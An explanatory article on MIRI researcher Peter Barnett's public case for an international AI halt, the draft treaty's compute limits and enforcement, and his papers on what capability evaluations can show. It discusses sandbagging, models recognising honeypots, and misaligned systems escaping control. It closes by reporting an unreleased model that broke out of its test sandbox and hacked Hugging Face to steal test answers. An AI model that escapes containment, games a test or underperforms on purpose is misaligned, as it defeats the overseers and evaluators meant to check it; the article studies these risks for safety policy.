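# Peter Barnett's public arguments on AI risk, on X and elsewhere

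## Who Peter Barnett is and where he makes his arguments

Peter Barnett is an AI governance researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to reduce existential risks from AI smarter than people. He argues that AI development on its current course carries a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction, and that the world should stop it until someone knows how to continue safely. He makes this case in papers with colleagues, in posts and comments on internet forums, and on X (@peterbarnett_).

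Readers often encounter Peter Barnett alongside Matthew Barnett (@MatthewJBar on X), who writes about the same questions and opposes a pause in AI development. The two disagree on every issue covered below. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, on the forum of the effective altruism (EA) movement, Matthew Barnett complains that many effective altruists now treat slowing AI as part of their identity, though he thinks the case for it rests on questionable empirical assumptions. He adds that a prominent effective altruist called him a "sellout and traitor" on X for co-founding an AI startup.

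### Career

Barnett trained as a physicist. He took a master's degree at the University of Otago in New Zealand and published research in quantum optics and quantum fluids, according to his MIRI staff page. In 2022 he joined the first cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and worked there with the researcher Leo Gao, according to his MATS profile. He also worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, on reward learning, which studies how a machine can infer from people's behaviour or judgements what it should aim for. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and later moved to its Technical Governance Team.

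He was still on that team in mid-2026. MIRI called him "Technical Governance Researcher" on its main site and "Founding researcher" in the governance team's entry on him. That entry describes his work as AI evaluations and their role in regulation, whereas MATS describes evaluations as earlier work and says he now focuses on strategy and governance plans. The MATS description is probably more current, since a May 2025 research agenda and a draft international agreement, both with his name on them, are about strategy.

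Barnett works on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose output includes a response to a US government proposal that would make developers report on their advanced models and computing clusters, and comments on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models. His most frequent co-authors there are Aaron Scher and David Abecassis. According to MIRI's team list, Scher came from alignment research in July 2024, while Abecassis was lead designer of the video game *Teamfight Tactics* and then did a MATS project on competition between the United States and China before joining. Barnett also recruits, and on the EA Forum he advertised an eight-week fellowship for 2026 that would pay $1,200 a week and take between five and twenty people. One of its main goals was to find permanent staff.

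### The terms of the argument

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models with computing power, or compute, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. People who want to restrict AI are interested in compute because it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which a government can find and count more easily than it can track ideas or code.

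Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially outperforms humans at all intellectual tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write about systems that beat human experts "in all cognitive domains and activities", and they think humanity is on course to build them soon. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a paper that jefftk (2026) revisits in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need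 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Barnett and his colleagues doubt that proviso. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and nobody yet has a dependable way to prevent this. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, written for a general audience, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call alignment an unsolved technical problem. They trace to it the incidents of summer 2026, when experiments inside AI companies led to cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would have come too late. This helps explain why MIRI targets development itself. However, MacCarthy and Beier ask for a milder measure, public oversight of how companies run their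 research.

The incidents best support MIRI's claims that AI systems can do serious things nobody wanted and that developers can fail to contain them. For AI to cause extinction, systems would also have to become so much more capable than their overseers that nobody could correct them afterwards, and most of the disagreement is about that step.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a hacking task inside a sealed computer network to see whether it succeeds, or give it a chance to cheat to see whether it does. Companies often cite the results as evidence that a model is safe to release, and Barnett has written papers on how well those results can support such claims.

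### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI did technical alignment research for most of its existence. Its job advertisement *Technical Governance Researcher* dates MIRI's shift towards communication and governance to the summer of 2023, some months after Barnett arrived. MIRI's leaders had come to think it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. If that is right, the remaining option is to get more time, which only governments can provide.

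The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, by the institute's communications manager, states MIRI's objective under the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI wants to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes nothing less will stop misaligned systems smarter than people from destroying humanity. Policymakers make laws by trading concessions, and MIRI fears this would turn a bill meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. MIRI thinks they will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they come to believe that building such systems would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore set out to convince them of this rather than negotiate the details of bills.

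MIRI did not expect to succeed quickly, so it added what it called a less dramatic request, that governments and AI companies install an "off-switch" now so they could shut everything down if they later decided to. It had in mind international controls on compute and streamlined procedures for using them. Barnett's team uses "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment internationally. The Off Switch would make possible a "Halt", an internationally coordinated stop to frontier AI development. A government can want an Off Switch before it has decided whether it wants a Halt.

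A shutdown in this sense is meant to be temporary. MIRI says in a footnote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, and that it wants humanity to build them once people know how to do so safely. Good's 1964 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. MIRI shares his hopes for the machine but wants to delay building it.

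In the strategy, MIRI also defended being blunt. Several people had told its communications manager that MIRI should be more diplomatic and keep to opinions already accepted in mainstream politics. The manager replied that plenty of organisations already do that, including some whose staff agree with MIRI in private but water the message down in public, and that audiences can tell when someone is managing them. Above all, MIRI thought it had to give its whole argument to justify such a large demand. It accepted that some people would stop inviting it. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially those with a background in national security, and the general public. MIRI also wanted to keep talking to technical specialists, partly because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

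To reach these people, the institute distinguished two kinds of material. "Rock" content, such as books, articles and a website, is meant to last for years. "Wave" content responds to the news and appears mostly in the press and on social media. MIRI pictured someone hearing about AI risk on a talk show or in a feed, looking up a book or site to learn more, and then following MIRI online, where they would keep seeing reminders. An X account like Barnett's is wave content in form, and the papers he co-writes are rock, but nothing ties his personal account to the plan. When he turned MIRI's 2021 written debates into a podcast with AI-generated voices, he told the EA Forum that he had done it "entirely in my personal capacity".

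MIRI planned a short book for general readers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025 and became a bestseller. In an anniversary post of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026 (So8res is Soares's forum name). Barnett, a colleague, helped to promote the book. Before publication he posted on the EA Forum asking people to consider ordering a copy, and one reader told him the book posts were becoming annoying. He replied that the book was for newcomers such as policymakers and was not meant to go "15 arguments deep in a LessWrong argument chain" (LessWrong is the forum where much of this debate takes place). He doubted that it would convince a handful of established sceptics, whom he named, including a "Barnett" who is evidently Matthew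 Barnett.

Critics of the strategy objected more to its confidence than to its honesty. One commenter put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20 per cent, and said that several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent this century if there is no global pause. The commenter added that MIRI's researchers seldom make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, so nobody can check their theory until it is too late. A second reader answered that outcomes can be easier to predict than how we get there, since scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 but nothing about the weather in two months. A third replied that climate forecasts for 2100 nearly always come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that MIRI should likewise be able to use its theory to predict something about the years in between. Someone then brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed that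 people would fly, since birds do, without knowing what an aeroplane would look like.

The third reader has the stronger argument. Leonardo's birds showed that flight was possible, and few people in this debate deny that a disastrous ASI is possible. But MIRI claims that disaster is likely, and if it is, some evidence of that ought to appear beforehand.

The forum essay *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* puts MIRI's estimate of the probability of doom above 90 per cent, which it says "disagrees with almost everyone else who thinks seriously about AGI risk" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth). Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, two researchers with long experience of the hardest arguments about alignment, give much lower figures, though higher than those of optimists newer to the subject. The essay concludes that when informed people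 confidently disagree this much, the field probably does not understand the problem yet. That counts against MIRI's certainty, but it gives little reassurance about building ASI in the meantime. None of these figures is from Barnett, who did not write the strategy and may not share all his colleagues' estimates.

### What he has put in writing

Barnett's posts on X are the least well documented part of his public record. Searches found no page that reproduces any of them in full, so his arguments have to come from other sources, which are not all equally authoritative.

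Barnett's writing on the EA Forum, where he writes alone and in the first person, comes closest to his own voice. His profile there, *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI*, is under the name peterbarnett and includes posts, comments and quick takes, which are similar in length and tone to posts on X. In the most important, an undated quick take, he urges people in AI safety to turn now towards stopping the growth of AI capabilities. Others discuss ultraviolet disinfection in shared offices, or whether groups that plan for a future after advanced AI will avoid ambitious visions of it because they sound strange. He labelled that last idea "Half baked and maybe just straight up incorrect". Some are jokes. He has also linked to his longer Substack piece about not spreading wild animal suffering through the universe. These writings are good evidence of what he thinks, but many are quick, and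 few include a worked-out argument.

The papers set out the arguments, but Barnett wrote them with other people. He wrote the 2025 agenda with Scher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists him third of four authors. Co-authors settle on wording that each of them can sign, and outsiders can't tell who began which sentence, so the claims in these papers should be attributed to the group. This matters little for the central claim, the call to stop, because it appears in the quick take he signed alone as well as in the papers. Only the papers go into detail on finer points, such as how a treaty should treat a particular kind of chip or research, and his private opinion on those could differ from the text.

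## The case for an international halt, and the objections to it

### Why catastrophe would be the default

Barnett gives his fullest account of why he expects catastrophe in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024). The paper starts from the work people will want AI to do, and considers systems that can carry out new science on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can write out the steps of such a project in advance. A customer can give a baker an exact recipe, but can give a cancer researcher only a description of success, such as a treatment that removes all the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

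A system that succeeds at this has to keep getting around unforeseen obstacles. Barnett and Gillen infer that it will behave like an agent that chooses actions to bring about an outcome, which they call approximate consequentialism. It will also have to learn new facts and skills as it works, so halfway through the project it will differ from the system its developers tested.

Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding its behaviour, but many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. A model that aims to give correct answers and a model that aims to please its graders act alike until the graders can no longer tell good work from bad. Barnett and Gillen therefore expect the finished system to have goals that nobody chose. Its developers could try to get useful work from it while restricting what it can do. But a project equal to years of human labour would give the system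 many chances to do something irreversible, and they doubt that such research can be both safe and much faster than research today. If the system escaped, it could advance almost any ambitious goal by taking control of limited resources that people also need.

The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, and Barnett and Gillen don't claim that aligned AI is impossible, only that current methods are unlikely to produce it. They ask readers who reject one step to assume it when reading the later ones. They were fairly confident of most of their individual claims, but thought the paper probably contained mistakes, and that a mistake could plausibly change the conclusion a great deal. That caution matters because the argument has so many steps. If six claims each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, all six would hold about 53 per cent of the time, which is alarming but well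 below the 90 per cent or more that critics attribute to MIRI.

The step from training to goals is the most open to dispute. Many goals fit the training behaviour, but this does not show which of them training will produce, because training does not choose among them at random and may strongly favour some. Barnett and Gillen say that they do not focus on these built-in tendencies, so the paper offers little response to a critic who thinks training favours roughly the intended goal.

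The argument implies that AI systems will pursue outcomes more persistently and become harder to supervise as they take on longer and less familiar projects. People can test this prediction before any catastrophe, and critics say MIRI's theory seldom makes predictions of that kind. Barnett and Gillen granted that the systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable or goal-directed. The cyberattacks of summer 2026 partly fit the prediction, but they do not establish that the systems involved had lasting goals of their own.

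### Four risks and four scenarios

The 2025 agenda takes this argument as background and asks what governments could do. Barnett and Scher name four risks:

- **Loss of control:** AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with people's interests, and probably causes extinction.
- **Misuse:** someone uses AI, deliberately or carelessly, to cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon.
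- **War:** great powers fight over AI.
- **Lock-in:** the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

They then compare four scenarios. In "Light-Touch", which resembles the present, governments mostly leave AI companies alone. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build ASI and uses it to dominate everyone else's AI development. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the means to stop AI development and later use them. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows.

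| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher's preference for a halt follows from the table, but the ratings are their own judgements, and the comparison is not quite even. They mark the National Project down for everything that could go wrong on the way, such as losing the lead or provoking an attack, while their low risk ratings for a halt seem to assume that it holds. They do acknowledge that a halt would be "difficult to implement", would slow the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy, since it leaves open how humanity would eventually build advanced AI. The four risk columns include none of these drawbacks, although a halt that collapsed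 could put the world back in a race.

They expect a halt to come in stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow, then a moratorium that could last decades or even centuries. Because few governments want any of this yet, the immediate request is for the Off Switch. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports at least that request and calls the case for "building the brakes" quite strong. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, a leading AI company, but writes in a personal capacity. Carlsmith argues that anyone who admits survival might require restraint, but still opposes having the option, in effect plans to die in those scenarios. Carlsmith thinks the hard questions are whether real governments can make restraint work and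 whether their attempts would do more harm than good.

### What the draft agreement would do

The treaty that Barnett drafted with Scher, Abecassis and Brian Abeyta is the most detailed answer his team has given to such questions. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that even this would justify a halt, so the proposal does not depend on the whole of the 2024 argument. More people could therefore accept it, but a reader who agrees with the 10 per cent figure still has to judge how much of the risk the treaty would remove and what new risks it would bring.

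The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would run the monitoring, and either country could veto its decisions. The limits on training depend on how much compute a developer uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban new training runs.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
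- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the ban would start lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The technical body could make exceptions for areas such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

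Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and suppose that its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 6.3 times the limit, so no member state could let a developer train the model without a special exception. The developer could get under the limit by either cutting the text to about 2.4 trillion tokens or shrinking the model from 70 billion parameters to about 11 billion. Either run would still need the inspectors' permission.

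If the model already existed when the treaty came into force, its owner could keep running it on monitored chips and could train it further, on up to about 24 billion tokens without permission and up to about 240 billion with it. At that point the extra training reaches 10²³ FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the original run's compute, and the ban applies. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because developers have already released the weights (the parameters) of many such models. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but they can stop large modifications.

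Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit as of mid-2025. The treaty would therefore go further than freezing AI where it stands, because new general-purpose models would have to use less training compute than many existing ones, which would stay in use. Application-specific research, such as work on medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

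### Hidden chips and cheaper training

An obvious objection is that someone will cheat. Barnett's replies to this and the later objections all come from the two co-written papers.

Scher and colleagues' plan relies on large-scale training needing thousands of specialised chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities it has declared to the coalition. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The coalition would use inspectors, cameras and power meters to check that nobody was using the chips for banned training, and would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is easier because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them.

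Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit and more than twelve to train the 70-billion-parameter model, so a secret cluster of that size is no great threat. Mid-sized clusters are more worrying. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for each chip, 1,000 hidden H100s could train the same model in about ten weeks. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips by its power lines and waste heat, but they say the prospects are unclear for 1,000 chips, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

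To close this gap they would add sales records, interviews with technicians, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the draft's wording would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and the right to act on what they find, so the two countries at the center of the treaty would rely more on spying than on inspectors to check each other's compliance.

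Training one such model in secret would not produce ASI, but the danger grows as better methods let a developer who breaks the rules do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than two years, and below 10²² FLOP, where training would not be monitored, in about six. A single invention can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced it by an estimated factor of 7.2.

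The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. States would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreads training across many small sites, or improves AI chips, and they would ban the most dangerous work. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but argue they are unavoidable because governments would otherwise eventually have to monitor home computers. They think enforcement is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. States could interview these people, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

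The reply is weaker on research than on chips, because research is harder to track. As a result, Carlsmith points out, any chips that escape control become more potent over time. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. In the agenda, Barnett and Scher suggest that secret progress might slow, since ideas get harder to find and rogue groups would lack resources. That could make a halt last longer, but nobody knows by how much.

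Delaying a halt makes the problem worse. The draft's limits assume the algorithms of 2025, and by its estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would achieve what took about 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier. Scher and colleagues also judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of ASI much just by being run. AI models have become far more capable since. If some can now do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control what existing models do as well as limit training, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

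### States that fear their rivals more

Most governments probably worry more about a rival with advanced AI than about AI that nobody controls. As long as they do, American officials may think the treaty would give up their lead, and Chinese officials may think it would make that lead permanent. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological advantage. They answer that a country which stopped alone would gain little safety. A Chinese company might catch up six months into an American pause, and someone else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries. They accept that neither government was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they also cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for superintelligence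 to be prohibited until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it.

Two governments can both believe that ASI would kill everyone and still suspect each other of building it, so understanding the danger may not be enough. The treaty's inspections are meant for that situation, and a staged plan would start with smaller steps, such as hotlines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The 2025 agenda is in tension with this approach. In it, Barnett and Scher ask how to concentrate AI development in the United States so that an American pause would gain more time, and their examples include tight export controls and subsidies. They acknowledge that some such measures could speed up AI development. The Chinese government would see the same measures as an attempt to win the race.

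Under the draft, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that pursued ASI. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These could apply to countries that never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and could still be targeted afterwards.

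Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it more credible and allows the treaty to limit it. A state that attacked would have to explain its reasons publicly, stop once the danger had passed, and submit to review by the Executive Council. For a country outside the coalition, however, this is close to the Threat of Sabotage scenario, for which Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high. They rated that risk as low under a halt, which makes sense only if nearly every capable country joins willingly.

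### The costs of delay and of concentrated power

A long halt would also delay any benefits ASI might bring, and some people would die before they could receive them. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their plan, along with costs to industry and financial markets. They reply that people would still have today's models, and that their proposed treaty allows a long halt but doesn't require one. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had built up a record of success over several years and agreed on methods that work for ASI, and strong controls on misuse were in place.

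Alignment researchers, though, learn partly by experimenting on capable models, so a ban on better models could slow the research that is supposed to end the halt. Some hope to have AI do much of this research. Scher and colleagues accept that such a plan might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". Systems weak enough to be safe may not solve the problem quickly, and any that are capable enough may be misaligned themselves. The exceptions in the draft could let some safety experiments go ahead under supervision. Carlsmith thinks going further would be difficult, because an international body that approved new steps in AI development might have to share algorithms and other secrets among rival countries. That would be hard to win political support for and would tend to centralise AI development.

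Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power or unwisely give ground to authoritarian states. Restraint could also create an overhang, a stock of unused progress that reaches an unprepared society all at once when the restraint ends. On concentrated power, Barnett and Scher answer that a treaty with the same rules for everyone is less likely to serve a dictator than a halt imposed by one victorious country. Scher and colleagues add that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling ASI.

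That second reply assumes an ASI that obeys its owners, which Barnett and his co-authors think current methods are unlikely to produce. If they are right about misalignment, the people at the company would not keep control for long. The reply works better for readers who expect alignment to succeed, since they have the most reason to fear whoever owns the ASI. The treaty would still be dangerous, because it would give two governments a veto over the most powerful computers in every member state. Barnett and Scher rate the lock-in risk of their own preferred scenario as "Mid", the same as for Light-Touch, so they do not claim that a halt improves on the present in this respect.

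### The version for general readers

In April 2026 MIRI published an unsigned plain-language account of the 2025 agenda. The *Summary* keeps the four risks, the four scenarios and the advice to build an Off Switch if a halt is not yet politically possible. It gives the ratings in prose instead of a table and leaves out the agenda's roughly 400 research questions.

MIRI's shorter text also drops some of the hedging. Barnett and Scher called a halt "the most credible path" to avoiding extinction, whereas MIRI calls it the only sufficient response. Barnett and Scher left open whether the United States should pause first or wait for others, while the shorter text describes an international pause as probably safer and more politically viable. It omits the three drawbacks they listed for a halt, and mentions the risk that a halt could help a dictator only in a footnote. It also simplifies "defensive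 acceleration" in a way that changes the meaning. Barnett and Scher described this as heavy investment in technology that protects people against attack, but the shorter text defines it as developing advanced military weapons for defence.

The shorter text came out five months after the draft treaty and includes none of its numbers. It describes a moratorium that must be global and enforceable, with governments monitoring chips and steering researchers towards safer work. It omits that many models already in use would exceed the proposed limit, and that Barnett and his co-authors would allow military strikes to enforce it.

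## How he judges model releases and companies' safety claims

In 2024, Barnett wrote two short papers with Lisa Thiergart, who was also at MIRI, on how far test results can support a company's claim that a frontier model is safe. *Declare and Justify* lists the assumptions a company makes when it infers safety from tests, and asks regulators to make companies defend them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, published a month later, separates the questions that better testing could answer from those it could not.

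Barnett and Thiergart were writing about the safety plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024. All three relied on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to design biological weapons. Companies need these tests because they cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Barnett and Thiergart quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called such prediction "a fun guessing game".

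### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

The plans work in roughly the same way. A company lists the ways a model could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the company holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk. If it fails, the company infers that the model is probably safe.

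A model that breaks into a test network can certainly break into similar networks. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on the model's abilities, since it may do more in the real world. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out, and there is no principled method for telling which.

Their best evidence comes from hacking. In the first results from the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers at Google then tested the same, unchanged model with better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts. Anyone who had used the first result to rule out this ability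 would have been wrong.

How much a test result tells us depends on how reliably the test detects a dangerous skill. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has such a skill. If the test would detect it nine times out of ten, the model's failure cuts that chance to about 2 per cent. If the test would detect it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 18 per cent. In either case, the company could truthfully report that its model had failed the test.

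A failed test is therefore some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and it may be strong evidence if the model fails badly at every part of the task. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities is most convincing when a model comes close to passing. A model that can do some parts of a dangerous task, or only just fails at all of them, might learn what it lacks from material in its context while it works, without further training.

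### What a company's claim leaves unsaid

Suppose a company builds a copy of a business's computer network, asks a new model to break in, and reports that all 100 attempts failed. The company concludes that the risk of hacking is no reason to withhold the model.

If the attempts were independent, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3 per cent, but only for these tasks and this set-up. Even there the figure is less comforting than it sounds, because someone who tried 100 times with a 3 per cent success rate would get in at least once about 95 per cent of the time. On Barnett and Thiergart's analysis, the result supports release only if several other things are also true:

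1. The testers thought of every serious way the model could help an attacker. A model may notice some that people miss, because it learned from far more material than any person could read.
2. Any model able to break into a real network would also pass the test. If a model could talk an employee into giving up a password, it might fail the test and still get in.
3. The testers got at least as much out of the model as any attacker will. They would need good scaffolding, many attempts, extra training on hacking, and a version of the model that the company had not trained to refuse.
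4. Attackers cannot get the same advantages. If someone steals the model's weights, or the company publishes them, attackers can do their own extra training and keep looking for better methods.
5. The model was trying. A model that recognised the test could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Barnett also applies the second condition, that a test should measure what people take it to measure, to claims of rapid progress. In a comment on the EA Forum post "AGI by 2028 is more likely than not", he told readers to look at the criteria for deciding whether AGI had arrived, which seemed to him "a very low bar".

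A company can meet more of the conditions for some dangers than for others. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle show that a model gives little help to criminals, because the testers only have to be better than the criminals at finding dangerous uses. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but outdoing a government's hackers is harder, partly because those hackers' abilities are secret. Under the fourth condition, a claim about the model also depends on the company's security, and in 2024 experts believed that determined states could steal the weights of frontier models.

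For a model that might act on its own, the third and fifth conditions become much harder to meet. Testers have to find everything the model could do by itself, including things no human attacker would think of. Where people already know the right answers, as with known software flaws, they can counter sandbagging by training the model on those answers, but this extra training cannot bring out an attack that nobody has discovered. Some researchers set up honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm unseen. A model that tries to do harm there has revealed a problem, but one that behaves well may be safe or may have recognized the test.

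A critic could reply that hiding an ability is a skill that weaker models lack. A company that tests each model thoroughly, and makes each one only slightly more capable than the last, might then notice the first clumsy attempts at hiding. That is a reasonable defence of careful testing, but it only works if abilities arrive gradually and in a predictable order.

### Testing for the next model

To decide whether to keep training a model, companies look for precursors, abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop when they see them. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden way in for attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities come in a natural order, but say that nobody can yet rigorously establish that order for the dangerous ones.

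A company can also test too rarely to find a precursor before the dangerous ability appears. Suppose it tests its models each time it has quadrupled the compute used to train them, and a precursor appears just after one of these tests. If the dangerous ability appears at three times the compute of that test, the company will find both at once in its next test. More frequent tests would help, but not if the two abilities have a common cause and appear together. Counting compute isn't enough either, since algorithms and training data improve too.

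Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about tracking these inputs than about the other assumptions about future models, provided that companies have to report the inputs honestly. They are less hopeful about using the inputs to make a forecast, because forecasters normally earn trust through a record of correct predictions, and there may be too few generations of models left to build that record before one is dangerous.

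### What they would require of companies

Barnett and Thiergart still want companies to run the tests, and object only to using them as an argument for safety when nobody can defend the assumptions behind them. Under their proposal, a company would publish each assumption with its justification, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, and outside experts would review the list. Regulators could stop development, and some kinds of deployment, if the tests showed too much danger, if the company gave no list, or if the reviewers found its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

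Barnett and Thiergart call this a practical measure to increase transparency, but it would do much more than inform people. They say nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions for models that act on their own. A regulator who treated frontier models as high-risk and applied the rule strictly would therefore have to stop their development, creating a halt through domestic regulation instead of a treaty. Companies could fairly complain that the rule demands evidence no developer can supply. That lack of evidence is a good reason to stop if the danger is as great as Barnett believes, but if the danger is small, the rule would block useful systems because of risks that testers cannot rule out.

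*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible version of the same duty. AI providers would have to support their claims with evidence, but assessors would decide how much based on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. Extinction is the most severe harm and cannot be reversed, so an assessor who took that risk seriously might end up close to Barnett and Thiergart's standard. The paper also warns against treating a completed documentation checklist as proof. A company could easily turn a published list of assumptions into a similar formality, so Barnett and Thiergart's proposal depends on reviewers independent enough to reject the list.

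In December 2024 Barnett and Thiergart admitted that they had no adequate answer to what should replace the current approach. Their interim advice was more modest:

- Independent auditors should get the same access to a model as its developer, including versions without safety training. They could test first, let the company run its own tests, then review the company's work and follow up.
- Companies should commit to stopping when a model crosses a set limit, and set the limit well below the point of real danger because tests miss things. Trusted outsiders should be able to check that they keep to it.
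- Companies should build several layers of security against outside attackers, their own staff, and models that try to copy themselves out.
- They should keep watching models for signs of misalignment, and fund research into better grounds for confidence than capability tests.

They expected that once a model crossed a limit, there would be strong commercial and political pressure to find a quick fix, or to say that the science of testing was too young to justify stopping. In their view, a company should therefore stay stopped until it has a principled argument that it is safe to continue.

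### The July 2026 attack as a test of the argument

Barnett and Thiergart's papers came out more than a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is directly relevant to them because it happened during an evaluation. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off. The model broke out of the sealed environment and then into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

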